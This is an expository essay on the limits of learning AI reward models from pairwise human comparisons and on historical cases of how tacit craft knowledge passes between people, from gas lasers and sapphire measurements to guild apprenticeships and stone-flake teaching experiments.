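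Let loaf A have darkness 7 and loaf B darkness 5, and let both have saltiness 4. The difference in their scores is 2w₁ + 0 × w₂. If the baker chooses A 73% of the time, this difference is 1.0, so w₁ is 0.5. Her choices between these two loaves can't show whether she likes or dislikes salt, because w₂ doesn't affect the difference.

Movva and colleagues call the features that differ within a dataset's pairs its *measurable* preferences, and those that predict the judges' choices its *expressed* preferences. Measurable preferences depend on where the answers come from, as two of their datasets show. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment's came from a single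 model instructed to produce four answers reflecting diverse values, and they differed much more in content. Judges in the two projects could therefore express different parts of their standards.

If darker loaves are always sourer by the same amount, the comparisons determine only the sum of the weights on darkness and sourness. A learner given only photographs will assign the whole effect to the crust's darkness.

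If the hidden feature varies independently of the others, the learner underestimates their effects. Suppose the crust favours loaf A by 1.0, and the smell, which the photographs don't record, adds or subtracts 2.0 with equal probability. The baker picks A 95% of the time when the smell favours it and 27% of the time when it doesn't, or 61% overall. From the photographs, the learner infers a gap of only 0.45, which is in the right direction but less than half the true size. The baker's choices also appear more random than they are.

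One remedy is to ask the judge which features mattered. Peng, Sun and colleagues tried this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), using imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour, weight and smell. Judges chose between two mushrooms and also said which features had decided their choice. The learning algorithm treated any feature a judge didn't mention as irrelevant, swapped those features between the two mushrooms, and added the altered pairs to its data with the same choice. It needed fewer examples to learn an accurate reward model than it did with choices alone, especially when few features mattered. In a study with 36 people, judges who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, although with 12 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate difference.

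This is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it looks, because the researchers gave participants a scoring rule and taught them to calculate with it instead of having them use their own standards. The participants therefore almost certainly knew which features mattered. The magazine editor who prefers a paragraph for its rhythm might name the wrong feature, or none, as the reason. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into features, and that swapping a single feature between two texts may be hard.

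*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that finds dimensions along which the items differ, then puts its inferences about the judge's preferences into words so that the judge can respond. The system uses these responses, along with the judge's choices, to fit the preference model. This demands less of the judge than describing preferences unprompted. An editor who could never have volunteered a preference for sentences that end on a stressed word may still recognise it when the system describes it. The method could therefore bring out relational tacit knowledge that nobody had noticed, provided that the system has a dimension for it.

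### Circumstances nobody records

The right form of address depends on the situation. Suppose a company trains a model to write emails, using judges who know the situation and prefer first names in 60% of cases and titles in 40%. If the training data doesn't include the situation, the learner will give first names the higher score. A model trained to maximize that score will use first names everywhere and be wrong in 40% of cases. Collecting more comparisons without recording the situation will not correct this.

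Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. It includes anything that affects the judge's choice but does not reach the learner, such as the occasion, the judge's identity or the judge's instructions. They proved that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks items the same way as the *Borda count*, a voting rule.

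In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Ranking candidates by total points is the same as ranking them by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival. Preference learning gives the same order because the total penalty in fitting is lowest when each item's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and an item with a higher learned score always has a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common.

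The rule has odd consequences once there are more than two options. Suppose some emails use a bare surname ("Dear Okafor"). In the informal 60% of situations, judges prefer first name, then title, then bare surname. In the formal 40%, they prefer title, then bare surname, then first name. For every 100 situations, the points are:

| | Informal (60) | Formal (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 120 | 0 | 120 |
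| Title | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Bare surname | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The learner now ranks titles highest, although first names still beat both titles and bare surnames 60 to 40. Adding a third option that is never the best one reversed the result without changing anyone's opinion of first names or titles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this is a known failing of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other head to head.

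Titles may not be the worse choice here. They are never the worst option, and a reader who expects a title may mind a first name more than a friendly colleague minds a title. The learner reached this result by counting wins against whatever else was in the dataset, without any information about who would mind or how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users vote against the information, the chatbot learns to leave it out, even if it would only briefly annoy them and would show the other 20% how to afford college. But they also prove that preference learning recovers the order of the options' average values if hidden context affects every option's value in the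 same random way. That condition fails whenever a circumstance favours one option, as a formal setting favours titles.

Their remedy is to fit a range of scores to each item instead of a single score, so that a wide range indicates that something is missing. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, half from judges asked to pick the more helpful answer and half from judges asked to pick the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both halves, without labels to tell them apart, preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, against 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The learner can therefore become cautious where its evidence conflicts, but it still doesn't learn which circumstances call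 for which answer, such as when to write "Dear Dr Okafor".

It may be unclear whether circumstances caused a disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a pair on which anonymous judges split evenly. Every judge might be choosing at random, half might always choose A and the other half always B, or none might have a preference but all had to pick one. The learner gets the same 50:50 split in all three cases, but it should average out the errors in the first, adapt to the user in the second, and ask another question in the third.

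Two changes to the questions separate these cases. The first is to ask some judges the same question twice. Suppose 60% of the judges come from informal offices and always choose first names, and the rest always choose titles. Two judges picked at random will then disagree 48% of the time, but a judge will never disagree with herself. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between those two rates measures lasting disagreement. The second change is to let judges say that they have no preference. Both changes add little work, since developers could use them on a small part of the data. But they reveal only that judges differ consistently, so someone still has to discover that offices are the reason.

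### When one score is enough

The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that every item has a score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead with the information in the data. For each context, and each pair of items that judges compare in it, the data contain the probability that one item beats the other. They call these probabilities the *conditional preference distribution*. It contains no scores, no reasons and no information about pairs that never occur.

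One score per item can represent the list if and only if the odds multiply consistently. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C at odds of 6 to 1. The odds for the forms of address are not consistent in this way. First names beat titles at 3 to 2 and titles beat bare surnames every time, so a single score per form would require first names to beat bare surnames every time too, but they do so only at 3 to 2. If the learner had data on whether each email was formal or informal, it could fit separate scores for the two kinds, and the inconsistency would disappear.

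Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a consistent score. If one process produces the winning answers and another produces the losing ones, independently for a given prompt, then an answer's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the first process is to produce it than the second. Conversely, any list that a single score can represent could have arisen in this way. Developers break the independence when, for example, they make the better answer by editing the worse one, and a single score may then fit the data badly.

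When no single score fits, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, giving most weight to the pairs that judges compared most often. In an experiment with artificial data, after about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for a model trained on data that a single score could represent and 6.6 points for one trained on data that no single score could represent. The second model's scores had settled just as well, so a developer who checked only whether training had converged would not have noticed the larger error.

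Two properties of the data determine how fast a learner gets the order right. One is the *margin*, the size of the gaps between scores, because small errors can reverse the order of two items only when their scores are close. The other is *connectivity*, whether the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. If the baker compares white loaves only with white loaves and rye only with rye, the learner can rank the loaves within each group but can't rank a white loaf against a rye.

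Pukdee and colleagues checked this on four real datasets. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four models on general chatbot requests. The model trained on Anthropic's comparisons had wider margins than the one trained on Reddit posts but was less accurate (74% against 78%), apparently because its data overlapped less with the test data. Four datasets are too few to establish a general law, but the result fits the theory and suggests that adding comparisons between different kinds of items may help more than adding more comparisons of the same kind.

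### Order and importance

In the Pell Grant example, the learner lost both which students needed the information and how much they needed it. The second loss can occur even with a single judge whose preferences never change.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 on some scale of value. Model B makes improvements worth 0.2 each on the other two. A judge who compares the answers prompt by prompt will prefer model B on two of the three, but anyone choosing between the models would choose A.

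No method of training on ordinal feedback can always select the best available model. The proof uses two models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They will supply identical comparisons, so any training method must give them both the same model, which will be the wrong choice for one of them. The proof requires a trade-off between prompts. If a single model could give the best answer to every prompt, the comparisons would be enough to find it.

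The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently judges choose, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that consistency is different from importance. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Because both preferences approach 100%, the model treats the two improvements as about equally large. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison per pair, so consistency can't be observed for a particular pair and has to be estimated from similar ones.

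Consistency also depends on how hard the items are to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on the economics of choice, explains that choices between pairs cannot in general separate difficulty from value without further assumptions. Sometimes, though, they can show which of two comparisons is harder. Suppose the baker picks white loaf A over white loaf B 90% of the time and over a rye loaf only 70% of the time, but picks B over the rye 60% of the time. Since the baker prefers B to the rye, he should pick A over the rye more often than over B. He picks it less often, which suggests that a white loaf is harder to compare with a rye than with another white, perhaps because the baker values white and rye for different things.

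Another way to recover strength of preference is to ask about it indirectly. The 2024 workshop paper *Comparing Comparisons* proposes showing a judge two pairs, asking which is easier to judge, and then asking for a verdict on that pair only. This spares the judge the harder comparisons, and an easier pair presumably has a larger gap between its two options. The method improved learning on standard tests. But it measures how obvious a difference is, so the objection about spelling mistakes still applies, because an editor can spot a misspelt word more easily than a subtle libel even though the libel matters more.

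Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on pairs of chatbot answers, without spending real money. The labellers reported that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. One labeller put the value of replacing a spreadsheet error message at 6.34, and of replacing one adequate explanation of "nuclear family" with another at 0.13. The researchers rescaled each labeller's figures to make them comparable.

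The researchers then tested whether training on the amounts people would pay worked better than training on their choices. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments selected the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for training on choices. In the 48 of 401 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments was right 92% of the time and training on choices 33%. With ordinary chatbot training, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (52% and 51%). When the researchers weighted each case by what people would pay, training on payments led by 57% to 53%, but it did worse on style.

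One would expect this pattern if the payments carry real information about importance. They helped the learner direct its effort but did not make it better at telling good answers from bad. They also suggest that people can express some of their sense of importance without explaining it, just as they can express a preference. A baker may not know why a burnt base matters much more than a lopsided top, but she could probably put a price on each.

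### Strategies that seldom win

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) extends the argument from single answers to the general strategies that produce them. It too uses an analogy with voting, but here the voters are users' questions and the candidates are the model's strategies for answering. Each question ranks the strategies by how well they answer it. Training has to choose a strategy without being able to treat every question individually.

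Suppose there are three questions that the model cannot tell apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. With numbers filled in, their example looks like this:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C is nearly perfect on every question and has by far the highest total. But it never gives the best answer, so A gets more points and standard preference learning chooses A. Zhao and colleagues call C a *compromise candidate*.

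Their main theorem shows that the problem extends beyond the Borda count. For any initial model and any method of training on comparisons, there is some goal for which the result falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free, and the learner can choose which ones to ask for.

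The theorem rests on substantial assumptions. It treats training as choosing among strategies the model already has, although researchers dispute whether training can also add new ones. It also assumes that there are far more kinds of question than strategies, and that the model cannot always recognise which strategy a question needs. Because it is a worst-case result, it shows that a bad goal exists for every method, but not how often developers will meet one.

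Earlier researchers had shown that preference learning can find the best model if judges err exactly as the usual Bradley–Terry formula describes, because the learner can then infer the size of each gap in value from choice frequencies. Zhao and colleagues answer that this conclusion depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can check. Suppose the probability of choosing an answer is instead its value divided by the sum of the two values. Answers worth 2 and 1 would then produce the same choice frequencies as answers worth 200 and 100, and the learner could not tell which question mattered more. Under this rule, the worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

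The problem affects strategies more than style. A judge can see in a single answer whether it is polite or well organised, and a polite answer tends to win most of its comparisons. A careful strategy improves only some answers. When a model solving a mathematics problem goes back to recheck a step, it usually wastes time but occasionally catches an error. Suppose rechecking makes no difference to the result on 80 problems out of 100 and corrects the answer on the other 20. If judges prefer the shorter solution when the results are the same, a strategy without rechecking wins 80 comparisons and loses 20, although it gets 20 more problems wrong.

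Zhao and colleagues tested the first half of this account. For each of 50 problems in mathematics and reasoning, they took two correct answers from a model, one that went back over its steps and one that didn't, and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as a human judge might. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, whether its instructions were detailed or minimal. The judge was a language model, not a person, and because both answers in each pair were correct, the experiment leaves out cases where going back would have won. It does show that an answer that goes back over its steps usually loses when doing so was unnecessary.

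Much practical skill consists of such habits. A baker who checks the oven with a second thermometer will mostly produce the same loaves as one who doesn't, but slightly later. Her judgments of pairs of finished loaves would give a learner little reason to make the second check, and would discourage it if she also rewarded promptness.

Developers can instruct judges to reward careful habits, but only if they already know which habits are worth having. They can also tell judges to call a tie unless one answer is much better, which helps where answers mostly either succeed or fail. The most general remedy that Zhao and colleagues suggest is a small amount of cardinal feedback, such as flagging very bad answers or saying how large some of the differences are. They cite a voting method that uses such ratings to keep the shortfall within a fixed factor, however many strategies there are. The number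 of ratings it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Judges would then need a consistent scale, which comparisons were meant to avoid, but they would use it only occasionally.

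## How craft skills have passed from one person to another

Craft learners usually watched, helped and tried the work themselves while a master corrected their mistakes, so it is hard to tell which of these the learner learned from. Failed transfers are often more informative, because a learner who had full instructions and still could not do the work was missing something, and sometimes people later found out what it was.

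### The laser that nobody built from print

In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. It became known as the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later members of the North American laboratories they had learned from.

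Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although much had been published and several had tried. The early articles served mainly to claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it.

The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the 12 links that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work. One visit was often not enough, and builders failed, went back and asked again. Their informants also had to have built a laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

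Other builders also made Bob Harrison's mistake of using electrical leads that were too long. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, too far from the top electrode. The diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they are. Visitors to a working laser could see where the capacitor went.

Written instructions could also be too exact. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine electrodes to these equations found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets of electrodes worked perfectly. Collins estimates that sharing the discovery that rough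 shapes worked could have saved about six months and £2,000.

The leads and the banister rail are relational knowledge in Collins's sense, because each can now be explained in a sentence. But a learner at the time could not have got that explanation by asking, because the people with working lasers did not know it either. One of these people had four conflicting theories of how a later version worked. Secrecy also contributed to the failure of the articles, because the British universities saw one another as rivals and showed visitors only part of what they had.

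The case is useful here because every builder could tell for certain whether a laser worked, just by trying it. For most of them, that was not enough to get one working. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not explain why it failed, and gave up. A failure doesn't show which of a hundred features is at fault. Having a working laser for comparison may not help much either. According to Cardiff University's summary of a later paper, Harrison had enormous difficulty building his second laser, although his first, which he had also built himself, stood working on the other side of the room.

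On the other hand, the banister rail shows that a builder with a reliable test can find a solution that no teacher had. As a sign that reinvention was possible, Collins also mentions a British and a French laboratory that built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

Collins admits that the field suited his argument unusually well, because it was new and much of the knowledge took the form of visible hardware. The finding about written sources comes from a few laboratories, but they include every British one that Collins could find by asking each laboratory to name others. Pinch (2013) questions some of the examples in Collins's work on tacit knowledge and the conclusions Collins draws from them.

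### The grease on the thread

A later case includes something closer to an expert's comparisons. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists in Glasgow who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement. A material's quality factor, or Q, describes how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Mirrors with a high Q add less noise to gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had got much above 50 million.

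The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the ringing dies away. Energy also escapes through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air. These losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(thread) + 1/Q(clamp) + ...

Here Q(thread) is the reading the experimenter would get if friction at the thread were the only loss, and so on. Suppose the values are 400 million for the crystal, 20 million for the thread and 100 million for the clamp. The measured Q is then 16 million. Perfecting the clamp raises it only to 19 million, a gain the experimenter might dismiss. But eliminating the friction at the thread first raises the reading to 80 million, and perfecting the clamp then raises it to 400 million. The effect of an improvement depends on what else is wrong, so someone who judges each change by its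 result can abandon one that is essential.

In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The group later worked for three weeks on a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, trying 20 different suspensions, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

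Much of what the Glasgow group learned was easy to state afterwards. Checkhov used a very short suspension because its vibrations were less likely to match the crystal's. He used fine silk thread where the group had used steel piano wire. He accepted a poorer vacuum for exploratory runs, which halved the pumping time from about two and a half hours. Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and his colleagues showed a very short suspension in a diagram, but a reader could easily assume the diagram was only schematic. The book also recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal.

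Nobody could say exactly how much grease the thread needed. Checkhov greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied the ear method but found that some people's skin was too dry, so they noted changes from "George-grease back to Fred-grease" in their notebooks. Another method was to hang the crystal in a thicker greased thread first, leaving a thin band of grease for the fine thread to sit in. After one slightly disappointing run, a physicist told Collins that the band had looked a little too thin. He could not give a thickness, but he had a feel for it from experience.

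This judgment looks well suited to pairwise comparison. Somebody could photograph the bands, pair the pictures and label each pair with the band that gave the higher reading, without needing an expert to choose. A learner might come to recognise a good band without anyone describing it, but would still have to draw a thread behind an ear and lay it evenly. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, class such handling of equipment as somatic.

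The group's leader, whom Collins calls Donald, described how Checkhov taught. Checkhov would suggest a slight modification, and the readings would improve. Or he would say that a certain change would make things worse, and he was right when they tried it. These comparisons between two set-ups were unusually good because the set-ups differed in only one respect, everyone in the room could see which, and the instrument soon confirmed the verdict. Checkhov also decided which changes were worth discussing, which was probably a good part of his skill. Verdicts on ready-made pairs do not convey that part to a learner.

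Donald said that, most of all, they had learned patience. In the past, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would go on for days, varying the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result. Comparing finished measurements would not teach this patience, because a reading doesn't show how many attempts preceded it. A written account could, and Collins proposes that experimenters publish a rough measure of difficulty. In his made-up example, a team reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven. Scientists leave such figures out because the conventions of scientific writing would make them look like a sign of weakness.

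Personal contact was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently replicated the Russian results with a tungsten wire. But contact affected how long people were willing to keep trying. The Glasgow group became convinced within days of arriving in Moscow that the Russian figures were right, although they had not seen a single high reading, and they remained convinced through months of failure.

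### Whether a skill can be lost

Tacit knowledge that exists only in people should disappear when they stop practising and teaching it. MacKenzie and Spinardi studied this possibility in a 1995 paper, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only.

The designers had a great deal of explicit knowledge: well-established physics, half a century of records and computer models with up to a million lines of code. Yet they insisted that they also needed judgment, for example about which parts of a model to trust. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

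New nuclear weapons designers learned by working beside senior designers, who reviewed their simulations and their interpretations of test results. The reviews could be brutal, and one designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one in twenty proposals would reach a full test. Like preference feedback, these reviews judged finished work. But they came with discussion and years of shared work, and until nuclear testing stopped, designers could also check their judgment against test results.

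MacKenzie and Spinardi also describe designers giving decisions to people who didn't work alongside them. Factories often produced parts with a small nick or scratch. Throwing them all away would have cost too much, so the factories sent a report on each to the laboratory, where designers decided whether the defect mattered. In the late 1980s the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. Anyone who kept the reports and decisions could probably have learned to predict the answer for common kinds of scratch, which would have given them a small part of the designers' judgment but none of their ability to design.

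Attempts to copy the atomic bomb offer a different kind of evidence. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that Soviet physicists then took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project. These delays don't measure the missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which alone might account for most of the four years. The designers' testimony also needs caution, since MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on testing.

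They conclude that if nobody designed or built such weapons for about two generations, later builders would have to reinvent them. They compare these builders to archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. The tools may be excellent, but nobody can be sure that the archaeologists strike the flint as the original toolmakers did.

A smaller loss did occur after the United States closed the plant that made Fogbank, a material for warheads. Many experienced staff retired, and the plant had kept few records of the process. Restarting production was difficult. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the problems were eventually solved and that the new material is at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by opponents of the weapons programme, argues that others had used the loss to justify new warhead designs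 and that a modest effort was enough to reverse it. It cites the Los Alamos laboratory's own account, which traced the trouble to an impurity. If the original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, they could not have mentioned it in a manual or an interview. Their judgments of finished batches would not have identified it either, but an old batch and a new one compared side by side would at least have differed in it.

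### Furnaces, workshops and recipes

Eighteenth-century France ran a long campaign to acquire British industrial techniques by spying, smuggling machines and recruiting workers. Britain had legislated against the practice in 1719. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* (Harris, 1998) examines the campaign, which particularly targeted the new coal-based industries. Harris's main finding, as summarised in the Society for the History of Technology's *John R. Harris*, was that machines were comparatively easy to transfer, but the techniques of heating with coal, in industries such as glass and steel, were much harder because they rested on tacit, "fingertip" knowledge.

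A smuggled machine brings much of its design with it, but a furnace needs somebody who can tell from the look of the fire and the melt when to stoke and when to wait. Drawings show little of this, so the French tried to hire the men who could do it. That is good evidence that the skill went with the person, but weaker evidence about why transfers failed, because, as ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* notes, skilled migrants often struggled with unfamiliar raw materials and tools. A furnaceman who had only ever burned one kind of coal might judge a fire very well at home and poorly abroad because, like the baker with her flour, he would have had no reason to notice something that never changed.

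Most craftspeople learned by spending years as apprentices to a master. The economic historian S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that craft guilds survived for centuries largely because they protected this arrangement. An apprentice could leave just as he became useful, and a master could fail to teach him, so both needed somebody to enforce the bargain. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie has replied that guilds mainly protected their members' incomes, and that people also learned trades without them. They disagree about who enforced the contract, but either way an apprentice got demonstrations, materials, errands and corrections together.

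De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr argue in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (2018) that techniques improved faster in Europe than elsewhere because European apprentices more often trained outside the family. In their model, an apprentice who can learn from several masters takes over the technique of the most productive one, so good techniques spread. The apprentice uses comparison to choose whom to copy, but the copying still takes place at the bench. Ó Gráda (2019), who studied watchmakers, calls the contribution of such skills to British industrialisation "an enduring source of debate".

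In many guilds, a candidate for mastership submitted a masterpiece, which the established masters accepted or rejected. Like a judge comparing two AI answers, they judged finished work by a standard they might have found hard to write down. But they used the verdict to certify a craftsman who had already trained. Guilds did not expect apprentices to learn a craft just by submitting work and hearing which pieces failed.

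Some craftsmen did write things down. The Making and Knowing Project, which the historian Pamela Smith founded at Columbia University, has reconstructed recipes from a French workshop manuscript of the late sixteenth century. One recipe uses the soft inside of a loaf to make a mould for casting. The author tells readers to prepare it under hot coals in the way they already know. Modern readers do not know, so they have to work out what sort of bread he meant and how warm it should be by repeatedly making moulds and seeing which casts come out sharp. The missing knowledge is relational, because the author could have written it down but saw no need to. As with the stone tools, a sharp cast proves that the method works but does not prove that it is the original one.

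### A grade in a box

People in some trades have conveyed a standard to strangers without a master present. Cotton merchants have to agree on the grade of bales that the buyer may not see until they arrive. The grade called Middling has a verbal description, but terms like "slightly leafy" also fit a good deal of cotton outside the grade. The US Department of Agriculture therefore prepares boxes of real cotton to represent its grades, and merchants' associations abroad have accepted them as a common standard since the 1920s. A classer lays a sample beside a box and judges whether the sample is better or worse.

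The box turns a question about the meaning of a word into a pairwise comparison, which a trained classer can make quickly. It also helps keep the standard from shifting. Two classers who work from a description can gradually come to apply it differently without noticing. If they have identical boxes, they can check which of them has changed. A box normally holds several samples of one grade, so it also shows how much cotton within that grade may vary, which is even harder to put into words.

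Reference samples can also show whether an item is good enough, whereas comparisons between two new items reveal only the gap between their scores. If the baker prefers loaf A to loaf B 73% of the time, A leads by 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but both may be unfit to sell. If she also compares A with a reference loaf that is just good enough, and picks the reference 88% of the time, then A falls short of the standard by 2.0 and B by about 3.0. The reference gives a learner a fixed point for her tolerance of imperfect loaves, which Collins considers collective knowledge. With seven references in order of quality, a judge who makes no mistakes can place a new item in three comparisons.

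Tea buyers use a similar method to keep a blend constant from harvest to harvest, tasting each new lot beside a sample of an earlier one. Wine teachers make the pair themselves. They add a known substance, such as a little green pepper, to a plain wine and let students taste it beside the same wine without the addition. The teacher names the one difference between the two glasses. This works like Checkhov's comparisons, except that the teacher can prepare the whole course in advance. Experienced tasters may still disagree with one another.

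A box of standard cotton samples fixes only what a classer can perceive in it, such as colour and scraps of leaf, and a grower can't learn from it how to produce whiter cotton. To use the box, a classer must already know how to look, and has usually learned by grading beside someone more experienced. Cotton also yellows with age, so officials have to make new boxes, which representatives of the trade meet to approve. The collective part of the standard therefore stays with the community that maintains it, and each new box reflects that community's latest agreement.

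### Verdicts without the rest of the lesson

Nearly all these learners received demonstrations, materials, shared work and verdicts together, so when a laboratory failed with the articles and succeeded after a visit, any of these may have helped. The failures show that the articles were not enough. Nobody sent the readers a list of comparisons to see whether it could replace a visit, so these cases can't show that comparisons would have been enough.

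The evidence is mixed on whether people can learn a craft skill from verdicts alone. Builders of lasers and experimenters with sapphire had an exact verdict after every attempt, and most still failed. Yet a few found their own ways to succeed, which suggests that verdicts carry enough information if the learner has time to search. Suppose success with sapphire depends on five choices (suspension length, thread, grease, clamp and vacuum), each with three plausible options, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The Glasgow group, working on its own, managed 20 suspensions in three weeks. At that rate, trying every combination would take about 36 weeks, and a sixth choice with three options would raise that to more than two years. An expert who can say which choices matter saves most of that time, and demonstrations save more.

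Searching by trial and error takes a language model far less effort than it takes a person, so the history of crafts may understate how much verdicts can teach a model, as long as it has a dependable judge. But that history probably overstates how much verdicts can teach a learner that has no thread, crystal or furnace to work with, because everyone in it who succeeded could at least handle the materials.

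## Experiments on learning from approval, correction and instruction

Apprentices got several kinds of help at once, but experimenters can separate these kinds by giving different learners different parts of a lesson. They have done this with a manual skill, perception, simple movements and the standards teachers use to mark essays.

### Making stone flakes

By 2.5 million years ago, human ancestors were striking sharp flakes from one stone with another to make cutting tools. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) taught the technique to 184 students.

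Each participant first spent five minutes trying out flakes of varying quality on leather and wood, which gave them some idea of what makes a good flake before they learned to make one. They then had a five-minute lesson in one of five versions, each of which added something to the previous one. After the lesson, they had up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from a single core, and then taught the next person in a chain. A trained experimenter taught the first person in each chain. The figures below are estimates for these first pupils, who all had a core and a hammerstone to practise with.

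| What the pupil received | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| Also a view of the tutor at work | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Also slower movements, a clearer view and help with the grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| Also gestures | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Also speech | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

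Watching the tutor made little difference. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the blow is too quick for an onlooker to see exactly where it lands and at what angle. The simplest kind of teaching, in which the tutor slowed down and adjusted the pupil's grip, raised the share of usable flakes from 58% to 72%. Speech mainly made each blow more productive. Pupils learned what to attend to from spoken terms such as "platform angle", the angle of the core's edge where the stone strikes.

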